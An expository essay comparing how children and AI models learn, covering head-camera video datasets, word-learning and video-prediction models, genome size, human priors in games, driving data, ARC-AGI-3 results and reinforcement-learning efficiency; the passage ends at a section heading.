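If sight supplies what text leaves out, a machine trained on what a child sees should learn some of what the child learns. Researchers can test this on a small scale because some families have let their young children wear cameras. Models trained on the recordings learn the names of common objects and a fair amount about how things move. They fall well short of children at learning words. The training method often matters as much as the number of hours of video.

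### Cameras on children's heads

SAYCam, the older of the two main datasets, comes from three children, S, A and Y, who wore a head-mounted camera for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) lists 221 hours of video for S, 141 for A and 137 for Y. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the organizers encouraged families to record one hour at a fixed time each week and another at a random time, which should have kept them from filming only playtime. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, those 26 months contain about 8,700 waking hours, and the camera recorded about 2.5 per cent of them for S.

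BabyView, whose transcripts Feng and colleagues used to train their text models, is larger and still growing. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this year's release, which has 2,701 hours from 51 children. The recordings add up to about eight months of one child's waking life, or about a sixth of the 16,000 hours in LeCun's calculation. Most of the families recorded indoors, and many have high incomes.

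A head camera roughly records what a child sees and hears. It follows the head, not the eyes, though eye-tracking studies cited in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) found that 80 per cent of infants' and children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. The BabyView camera has better sound and a taller field of view than earlier ones, but the speech-recognition program used in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) still had a word error rate of 35 per cent on BabyView recordings. A model trained on such transcripts therefore learns from worse data than the child did.

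### Words from one child's video

In an experiment published in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn what words refer to from 61 hours of S's recordings, less than 1 per cent of two years' waking time. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe how it worked. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers. Another turns each word spoken at that moment into a list of the same length, then averages these lists to represent the whole utterance. Training makes the lists for a matching frame and utterance more alike and the lists for mismatched ones less alike.

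More exactly, the network receives a batch of frames and utterances and estimates how likely each utterance is to belong to each frame. If vᵢ is the list for frame i and uⱼ the list for utterance j, the probability that they belong together is

P(j | i) = exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(vᵢ · uₖ / τ),

where the dot product measures how similar two lists are, the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the network distinguishes between them. Training raises the probability of the true match, and does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames. If people say "ball" in front of many different backgrounds, the ball is what the frames have in common. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, and many think that children learn some of their first nouns this way.

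In each test trial, the network received a word and four frames from S's recordings and had to pick the matching frame. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was less accurate on 64 categories in photographs from elsewhere. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from across the web, scored only 66.7 per cent on the 22 categories, so some of the errors probably come from ambiguous frames, such as those for "floor" and "hand".

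This was good evidence that a simple mechanism can link words to things in real home video, but it covered one child and a couple of dozen words. Vong and Lake have since automatically transcribed all of SAYCam and trained separate models on each child's data. On a new test with 41 categories, the best model reached 51 per cent for S, 49 for Y and 43 for A. A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see, which may explain the lower score.

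More video of the same child helped only a little. A model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos scored 56.9 per cent on the 22 categories, and one trained on all of S's recordings, about three and a half times the original amount, scored 63.2.

### Learning to name and learning to see

To name a cup, a learner has to recognize that a cup in a sink and a cup on a shelf are the same kind of thing. Frank and colleagues separated this visual skill from learning the names. They left already trained vision networks unchanged and trained only the word lists and the link between words and pictures. They used 2,441 hours of BabyView from the 48 children with recordings in English. Some of the vision networks had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others only from BabyView frames.

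With the best internet-trained network, the model matched words to photographs of 60 everyday objects 81.6 per cent of the time, again with four choices. With the BabyView-trained networks it beat chance but did far worse, no matter how much speech and video it had for learning the names. Yet both kinds of network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the problem seems to lie in the cluttered frames from which the model has to learn the names. The internet-trained networks also did better when the test used BabyView frames, so their advantage didn't come only from tidy photographs.

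A child's-eye video therefore contains enough to teach many nouns to a learner who can already see well. Frank and colleagues leave open whether infants acquire that ability from experience, inherit part of it, or keep developing it as they learn words.

Much of what people say around a child is also useless for learning nouns this way. An automatic rating found that only 10 per cent of utterances referred to something visible in the frame, and a check against human ratings suggested about 16 per cent. Training the best model on those utterances alone raised its score to 88.8 per cent, while training it only on the rest made accuracy fall sharply. The other utterances did help with meaning, since the word relations learned by the model trained on everything more closely matched people's judgments of which words are related.

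Researchers at Meta and several universities released a harsher test in May. For *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained every part of their models on 863 hours of BabyView, without any internet-trained components. The test offered two choices, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and it covered rare words, adjectives and grammar as well as common nouns. One model design scored 53.6 per cent and another 50.5. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 after training on a similar number of captioned pictures. The wider range of words presumably explains some of the contrast with Vong's more encouraging result.

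Lin and colleagues attribute the poor scores to how seldom speech matches what is on camera. As evidence, they shuffled the captions in the picture dataset so that many were paired with the wrong images. The better design still scored 61.2 per cent with three quarters of the captions shuffled, and fell to chance only when all of them were. This result supports their explanation, but it also suggests that mismatched speech isn't the whole problem, because the quarter of captions that were still correct is only moderately more than the 10 to 16 per cent of BabyView utterances that refer to something visible. The untidy pictures and short utterances, about five words on average, probably matter too.

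### The same words, tested on children

Parents have reported whether their children know many of the words in the noun test, so the model can also be compared with children. Frank and colleagues converted the amount of training data into age, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year and the average rate of speech in BabyView. A one-year-old knows few of the words, despite having been awake for longer than all the video the model learned from. Children's knowledge rises quickly over the following year, while the model's accuracy rises gradually from the start.

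Adding pictures didn't produce the acceleration that Frank found in children but not in text-only language models. The comparison is rough, because the model went through its data 20 times in random order, and a one-year-old may understand more than a parent notices. But neither of these seems likely to explain such a difference in the shape of the curves.

On a harder vocabulary test taken by children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 per cent. Many of the words never came up in the BabyView recordings, so the score depends both on what the recorded children heard at home and on how well the model learned from it.

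### From a billion years to five

Recognizing objects doesn't require speech, and estimates of how much video a machine would need to do it as well as a person have varied enormously. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks on up to 1,301 hours of film, including movies, head-camera recordings by adults, and all of SAYCam. The networks learned without labels, then received 13 labelled pictures for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard recognition test, the same number given to the people who had taken it. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the top five guesses. People score at least 90 per cent, and the best network scored 43.7.

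Orhan extrapolated the trend as a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of video. Each tenfold increase in video added about 4.6 percentage points for that network. The 46 points it still needed would take about ten such increases, or ten billion times as much video, which is more than a billion years. A different learning method gained about 7 points for each tenfold increase and would need about a million years of video.

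Estimates of this kind are very sensitive to small changes in the slope, which are multiplied over many powers of ten. The margin of error around the billion-year figure ran from 30 million to 300 billion years. Doubling the number of labelled pictures cut the two estimates to 2.3 million years and 6,400 years.

Two years later, Orhan reached almost the opposite conclusion by letting the network and the pictures grow along with the amount of video. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained 78 networks on up to about 5,000 hours and fitted the formula

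accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁)(a₂ log d + b₂)(a₃ log r + b₃),

where n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels in a picture. The three terms multiply, so a larger network with sharper pictures gains more from each extra hour of video. The best network in the experiment scored 59.8 per cent with 13 labelled pictures per category. With twice as many it scored 71.4.

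Orhan projected that 20,000 hours, together with four times as many parameters and pixels, would raise these scores to 83.5 and 93.6, of which only the second is at human level. Orhan equates 20,000 hours with 2.3 years by counting day and night, but a child would need about five years to be awake that long. According to the projection, a model would need around 31 years of waking experience to match people on distorted and unusual pictures.

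The later estimate is more believable because it extrapolates to four times as much video, rather than ten billion times as much. It is still a projection, and only a tenth of the video came from children. Orhan defends the mixture by citing a 2023 study with the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake, which found that models recognized objects about equally well after training on equal lengths of children's and adults' head-camera video. Frank and colleagues' results suggest caution, since networks that sort tidy photographs well can be much less useful for recognizing what is in a child's living room. Even BabyView has little more than an eighth of the 20,000 hours.

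### Adding pictures in BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge tested the related idea that pictures might help a model learn language from a limited number of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a track in which entrants could use up to 100 million words and as many images as they liked. The organizers supplied 2.9 million images with 50 million words of captions, and 50 million words of ordinary text. Three teams entered eight models, but none beat the organizers' baselines, so the track had no winner.

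The best of those baselines averaged 65.2 across the text tests, compared with 64.8 for the best text-only baseline and 75.7 for GPT-BERT, the winning text-only model. The best image baseline scored 52.7 per cent on basic knowledge of the world, barely better than guessing. The models differ in design, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the pictures. Half of the image models' word limit also went to captions, which are an unusual kind of English to learn from.

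Images have helped in narrower experiments. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) reports that models with little text learned some aspects of word meaning more efficiently when they also had images. With more text, models without images did as well or better. The models also had trouble combining what they learned about a word from images with what they learned from the words around it in sentences. Lin and colleagues found much the same with BabyView. When they further trained a language network to match speech to video, its average score on language tests fell from 72.4 to 71.4.

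A toddler gets both kinds of information at once and evidently uses them together. These results suggest that current training methods don't combine them, so the results are poor evidence about how much sight could contribute.

### Predicting pixels or a representation

Most of these models treat video as a collection of still images. LeCun's hope for video depends on prediction over time, so what the system has to predict matters a lot.

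Suppose a child is equally likely to reach for a cup with either hand, and a particular pixel will be black (0) or white (100) depending on which hand moves. Training usually penalizes a model by the square of its error. A prediction of 0 or 100 is wrong half the time, for an average penalty of 5,000. A prediction of 50 is always wrong, but its penalty is only 2,500. The model therefore learns to produce a grey blur where the hands might be.

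LeCun now favours the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation instead. An encoder network turns the hidden part of the video into a list of numbers, and a second network tries to predict that list from the visible part. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, but designers have to stop it from leaving out everything, because a list that was the same for every scene would be very easy to predict.

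In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) returned to predicting pixels but made the task easier. Their network receives one whole frame and scattered pieces covering a tenth of another, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The whole frame shows what things look like, and the pieces show how they have moved, which removes most of the uncertainty that causes smearing.

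The researchers then need no labelled examples to find out what the trained network has learned. To find the edges of a mug, they shift one small patch of it and see what else moves in the network's output. They count everything that moves together as one object.

After training on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life, the network could judge which of two points was farther away more than 90 per cent of the time. It tracked moving points and picked out objects about as well as several specialized systems trained on labelled data. It did nearly as well with 132 hours from a single child, even when it processed the recordings only once, roughly in order of the child's age.

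### Physics from 868 hours

Aw and colleagues also made a test of simple physics in which a hand moves one or two objects. The network had to predict, for example, what happens to an object when the hand moves its support. It scored close to 100 per cent on almost every type of question. So did the original V-JEPA 2, the video model that Meta developed along the lines LeCun favours, but a copy trained only on BabyView did not.

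Two methods therefore learned very different amounts from the same footage, which is strong evidence that the number of bytes a model receives doesn't by itself determine what it will learn. The result also counts against the view that predicting pixels is a dead end, at least for predictions a fraction of a second ahead. The team acknowledges that its network still produces blurry predictions when the future is uncertain, which limits how far ahead it can predict.

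The high scores are less impressive than they sound. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, so the network only had to do better than predicting no change. The test did not cover object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists, which psychologists have reported in five-month-old infants. Children didn't take any of the tests. The team assumed people would score near the maximum and used the best label-trained systems as a stand-in for people.

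The researchers also designed the procedures for getting answers out of the network. They suggest that evolution might have wired something similar into infants' brains. If so, infants start with something the video doesn't contain. The network also didn't learn what anything is called.

### Sixty childhoods of video

The original V-JEPA 2 was trained on far more video. Its paper's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, reports over a million hours of internet video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Even at one frame a second (224 by 224 pixels, with three bytes per pixel), a million hours comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about five times LeCun's current total for the child's eyes. That figure is for uncompressed pixels, so the real advantage is smaller.

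The model did well on tests of video understanding. It correctly named what people were doing with objects in short clips 77.3 per cent of the time. When it had to guess what someone in a kitchen would do next, its top five guesses included the right action about 40 per cent of the time, a record in 2025.

Watching videos doesn't teach a model what its own movements would do. The developers therefore trained another version on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. The model received a picture of the desired result and planned movements by predicting their effects. The arms could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere without any training for those tasks.

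This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's claim that a machine can learn useful things about the physical world by watching. So little robot data would hardly have been enough without the video. But a child can pick things up and put them down well before the age of two, after fewer than 8,000 waking hours, and can also ask for them by name. The abstract reports no test that children have also taken, so we can't say how close V-JEPA 2 comes to a child of any particular age. On the evidence so far, machines trained with present methods don't gain a child's range of abilities from as much sensory data as a child receives, or even from several times as much.

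### What the recordings leave out

A million hours of internet video also differs from 60 childhoods in what it shows. People choose what to film and upload, usually because something happens in it, and the camera is often fairly steady. A child sees the same kitchen every morning, from a head that keeps moving. Variety may matter less than it seems to, since Aw and colleagues' network did nearly as well when trained on BabyView as when trained on about 670 hours of much more varied internet clips. For V-JEPA 2 the difference in training data clearly mattered, but we can't tell how much of the effect came from variety and how much from having over a thousand times as many hours.

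Children also choose what to look at. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) describes training sets made from head-camera and eye-tracking recordings of 38 toddlers with their caregivers. Some sets followed the toddlers' gaze, while others followed adults' gaze or a random path across the picture. The researchers concluded that the toddlers' gaze helps a model learn to recognize objects. A model trained on recordings can benefit from the toddlers' choices, but it can't turn the camera toward objects it has trouble recognizing.

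Other people also help children learn words. A parent who says "cup" may be pointing at it or handing it over, and toddlers who pay more attention to such cues tend to learn words faster. Lin and colleagues write that models will have to learn to use cues such as gaze, pointing and shared attention. They add that speech often refers to something that has just happened or is about to happen, so a model that pairs each sentence with the video frame from that moment will miss the connection.

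The largest omission may be action. When S pushes a ball, a model trained on the recording gets images of the ball rolling away, but it didn't decide to push and can't push harder next time. Aw and colleagues imitate action by shifting patches of a picture and having the network predict what would follow, but the researchers choose which patch to move. They propose training a model to choose the patch itself and comparing its choices with the head and hand movements of the children in BabyView.

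## How much does each learner bring to a new task?

Before training, a language model's parameters are random numbers, and it gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. A newborn starts from a much better position, with working senses and a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Many people therefore object that it is unfair to compare a child with a randomly initialized network, and that the child's data should include whatever evolution supplied. A similar objection applies to older learners, who bring years of experience to anything new. How strong these objections are depends on how much a child can inherit, and on how well a model learns a new task when it can also draw on earlier training.

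### What fits in a genome

Most of what evolution passes on goes through DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record. The total is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each base pair. A base pair needs only two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. The smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pretraining. He roughly estimates that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome, which also has to specify other parts of the body, such as the liver and the immune system.

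The human genome, at 750 megabytes, is too small to encode a frontier model, but it could still encode some knowledge. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and at two bytes per parameter, three copies would fit in the same space.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Identifying one of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead. A rule such as "connect to the nearest cells in the next layer" takes very little space and can wire up a billion cells. Zador thinks the bottleneck may be helpful, because the genome has room only for fairly general rules.

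Zador and Patel draw different lessons from the genome's small size. Patel concludes that nearly all the learning must happen within a lifetime, while Zador emphasizes how much animals can do with hardly any learning, as when a foal walks within hours of birth. Both can be right, because a small set of rules can produce a lot of useful structure. The genome can plausibly specify reflexes, the layout of the brain, how connections change with experience, and perhaps a rough expectation that objects hold together, but it can't contain the words of a particular language or the layout of the family kitchen.

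Infants' early speech perception fits this division, because they inherit a broad ability that experience adapts to their own language. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite research showing that newborns can tell apart speech sounds from many languages. Between 6 and 12 months, babies get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at those of others.

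Dupoux and colleagues propose building machines in a similar way. An outer process, playing the role of evolution, would search for good starting states, and each machine would then learn from its own experience. The outer process would get much less feedback than pretraining. Evolution gets roughly one result per life, the number of surviving offspring, while pretraining gets a correction for every token.

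An experiment that Knoche describes gives some idea of how much a starting state with no facts in it might help a learner. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a language model's network on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns before training it on text. A different hidden rule generated each sequence, so the network could predict the next step only by working out the rule. The network then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that had started from random parameters. It also did better than one first trained on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. The gain is impressive for data with no words in it, but a 1.6-fold speedup explains very little of a gap of thousands.

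### Inheriting goals

Patel thinks evolution's contribution was closer to choosing the settings of the learning process and its loss functions, the formulas for the error that training tries to reduce. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were more important. Knoche puts the same proposal in terms of reward functions, the rules for which outcomes count as good. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the pleasure of company would then direct a child's learning toward useful things.

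The proposal fits a small genome well, because a rule for what to learn can be far shorter than a description of everything the learner learns. For example, the loss function for pretraining takes a line or two of code, and applying it to a corpus sets the values of trillions of parameters.

Knoche's best evidence is about curiosity. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must cross a room full of dangers and fetch a key before scoring anything. A program that learns only from points almost never gets that far by chance. Agent57, which also generated its own reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including this one. The added reward made the game learnable, but Agent57 still needed vastly more play than a person does.

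Some rewards are also hard to inherit. The tongue has receptors for sweetness, but no organ detects a parent's approval. To reward approval, the genome would have to refer to something the child can't yet recognize, and how it could is an open question. Knoche adds that these drives evolved over an immense number of lives, so anyone who wants equivalents in a machine will have to design or search for them. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and expects the explanation to be a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

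### A video game without familiar pictures

Experience gained after birth is easier to study, because an experimenter can change a task so that the experience no longer helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They didn't tell players the goal. They also made other versions, most of which changed only the pictures, not the layout, the dangers or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

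| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of the key, door, ladders and dangers | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures that hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hidden surfaces, with no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
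| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and so many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because the most frustrated players quit.

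Changing the pictures could have made the game harder for any learner, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learned by trial and error with a reward for curiosity. The full game was too hard for the program, but on a smaller one it needed about 4 million actions. Masking the objects, their meanings or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference, while making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture and so responds the same way to things that look alike. The program's designers had therefore given it a prior before it began to learn.

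The experiment is good evidence that earlier knowledge makes people much faster, by a factor of at least 11 in this game. It also suggests that the knowledge they lost does not fully explain their speed. People playing the unmasked small game made about 3,000 actions a minute, which would be 60,000 actions in 20 minutes. The program needed 4 million actions on an easier game, over 60 times as many.

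Part of the remaining gap may come from knowledge that the masking did not remove. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. Reversing the arrow keys alone raised their time to nearly 3 minutes. The program's design also dates from 2017. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

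A commenter on Knoche's post mentions research in which programmers gave a system ready-made notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. The system then learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do. Another commenter objects that it did not use deep learning. This limits what the result shows about current models, but the result still suggests that much of how quickly people learn comes from what they already assume.

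Such assumptions can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Twenty hours at the wheel

Patel's best-known example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and that Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion using its supervised self-driving software. These totals are about 330,000 times and 17 million times the teenager's distance.

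But the teenager has also spent 16 years judging distances, avoiding collisions and guessing what other people will do. Patel accepts this and says the companies still needed at least three or four orders of magnitude more data. Sixteen years contain about 80,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's miles would take 6.7 million hours, about 80 times the teenager's total, and Tesla's would take 330 million, about 4,000 times. Patel's estimate fits Tesla's fleet, but the difference for Waymo is closer to two orders of magnitude.

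Fleet mileage is a poor measure of how much driving the software needed to learn from. The cars covered many of these miles after they could already drive, and the companies didn't have to train on all of them. But the totals leave out the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo trains its software. The software also has to meet a higher standard than a driving test, which means handling events that most drivers never see. Knoche thinks the small computers in the cars also limit the software.

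Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with a fleet's records, but he thinks machines would still do worse in a fair comparison. He says no existing learning program could become a human-level driver after 30 hours of driving with little instruction, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

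Knoche concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. If he means continuous driving, that is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's practice but only about a fifth of the teenager's waking life. The example therefore mainly shows that people are very good at applying what they already know to driving, and that nobody has yet built a driving system that does the same.

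### Learning from the prompt

Language models transfer what they learned in training to new tasks through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while its parameters stay the same. For example, if a prompt defines a ⊕ b as twice a plus b and then asks for 3 ⊕ 4, the model can answer 10, even though the symbol probably never had this meaning in its training text.

It can do this because each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers for "3 ⊕ 4" therefore reflect the definition a few lines above. Some researchers have proposed that this process approximates the adjustments made in training, but others dispute that.

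Knoche compares this with a child who hears "zebra" while somebody points at a striped animal. The child already knows about animals, stripes and pointing, so one example is enough. Similarly, a trained model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. By this measure, a network that looks very inefficient during pretraining can look efficient afterwards. The child and the trained model are then both experienced learners, though they gained their experience from very different amounts of data.

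Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*", and that experts have to collect new data and retrain them when circumstances change. This seems too strong for what a model can do within a long conversation, but it is a fair description of what remains afterwards, because the model's parameters haven't changed. By contrast, a child who learns "zebra" on Monday can still use the word on Friday.

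### Games nobody has played before

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how efficiently a trained model learns something new. The test has 135 games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but is not given instructions or told the goal.

The designers tried to limit the games to what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out words, numbers and recognizable pictures. Dubey's team kept people from using knowledge they already had, whereas these designers tried to make games in which knowledge from books or the web would not help.

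The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so the test measures how much experience of the game a player needs and ignores how much thinking.

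The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games because it kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. Many individuals still failed at some of the games. The baseline for each level is the result of the middle performer, ranked by efficiency, among those who finished it, or the less efficient of the middle two when the number is even.

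Leading models did very badly at first. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten human players. The foundation's April revision, which used the easier baseline, put the best model at 0.50 per cent. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

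Those 62.7 points come from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and it affects what information the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's features for keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, or 96.7 per cent with its reasoning setting turned off.

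Memory had also made a difference for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 per cent with similar features, compared with 7.8 per cent in the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people who compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent were using scores from two different tests.

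The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the other harness may be fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. Under that second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from as little play as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

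It is less clear what the models brought to the games. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. As evidence, it cites an answer in which Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours, which was not in the prompt.

Training on similar puzzles may also have helped Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. The Decoder notes that these results don't show what data Anthropic used. They also aren't direct evidence about Astra. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, so direct memorization is unlikely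 to explain a score near 100.

The games are also much more clearly defined than most work. Their rules don't change, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize lists these as limits of the test and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

### Hundreds of experts for one skill

Patel anticipates the argument that pretraining only gives a model what evolution and childhood give a person. He replies that a trained model should then learn new skills with little help, but doesn't. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. By Patel's account, each new skill takes a model at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Data companies recruit such experts for skills that include polishing a Word document.

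The models also practise each task far more often than a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same task. A checking program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

So many attempts are necessary partly because a mark of right or wrong contains little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt provides at most

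−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

That is 1 bit when p is one half and only 0.08 bits when p is 1 in 100. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel contrasts this with predicting the next word. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent after "The sky is", training on the sentence corrects the model immediately, and the right answer provides nearly 17 bits. With reinforcement learning alone, the model would have to keep trying words until it happened to produce "blue".

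Long tasks make this worse, because a single result may follow thousands of tokens of work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. People can learn much more from a failed attempt, because they can usually see which step went wrong, or a teacher can tell them.

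One answer to Patel is that his figures describe how developers train a model, not what the trained model needs in use. A company that wants to sell reliable accounting help will pay for training examples of every awkward case it can think of, but the model might still have been useful without them if its prompt had included a manual and three worked examples. Astra's results support this answer for small games, where the model had no instructions and needed fewer moves than people.

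This answer doesn't fully rebut Patel's point. Developers probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on experts' data if prompts worked as well. Some of that spending would make sense even if they did, because training a skill once avoids repeating long instructions in every prompt, and the cost is spread over many users. But some of it probably buys skills that the models can't pick up from a prompt, especially ones that depend on months of practice and correction. An accountant starting a new job, for example, may have only one manager and last year's files to learn from, but is usually much better at the job by the following spring.

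## Could larger models or more computation close the gap?

A human brain has over 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. The largest language models have a few trillion parameters, and Patel puts the figure at roughly 5 trillion. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of such a model. Larger models need less text than smaller ones to reach the same prediction error. Perhaps a child needs few words because the brain is such a large network, and a model of that size would need few words too.

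The idea fits the different limits on brains and models. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text, and usually gets the best results from some of each. The length of childhood limits how much data a child can get, but natural selection could still favour a bigger brain, better priors and a better way of learning.

### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

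Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell from the cortex. That suggests a synapse count understates the brain's size. But they didn't test how many nerve cells it would take to imitate an artificial network. Much of the cell's complexity may also be unnecessary for computation. Byrnes compares the cell to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically even though a computer uses it as an on-off switch.

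A synapse count may also overstate the brain's size. An artificial vision network can apply one set of pattern detectors across a whole picture, while the brain needs separate copies for each part of the visual field. This effect is probably small, because the early visual areas contain only a few per cent of the brain's synapses.

Byrnes concedes that the size explanation is coherent, but he thinks it is wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. If he is right, a model could have as many parameters as the brain has synapses and still learn no faster than current language models do.

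### What unlimited size would save

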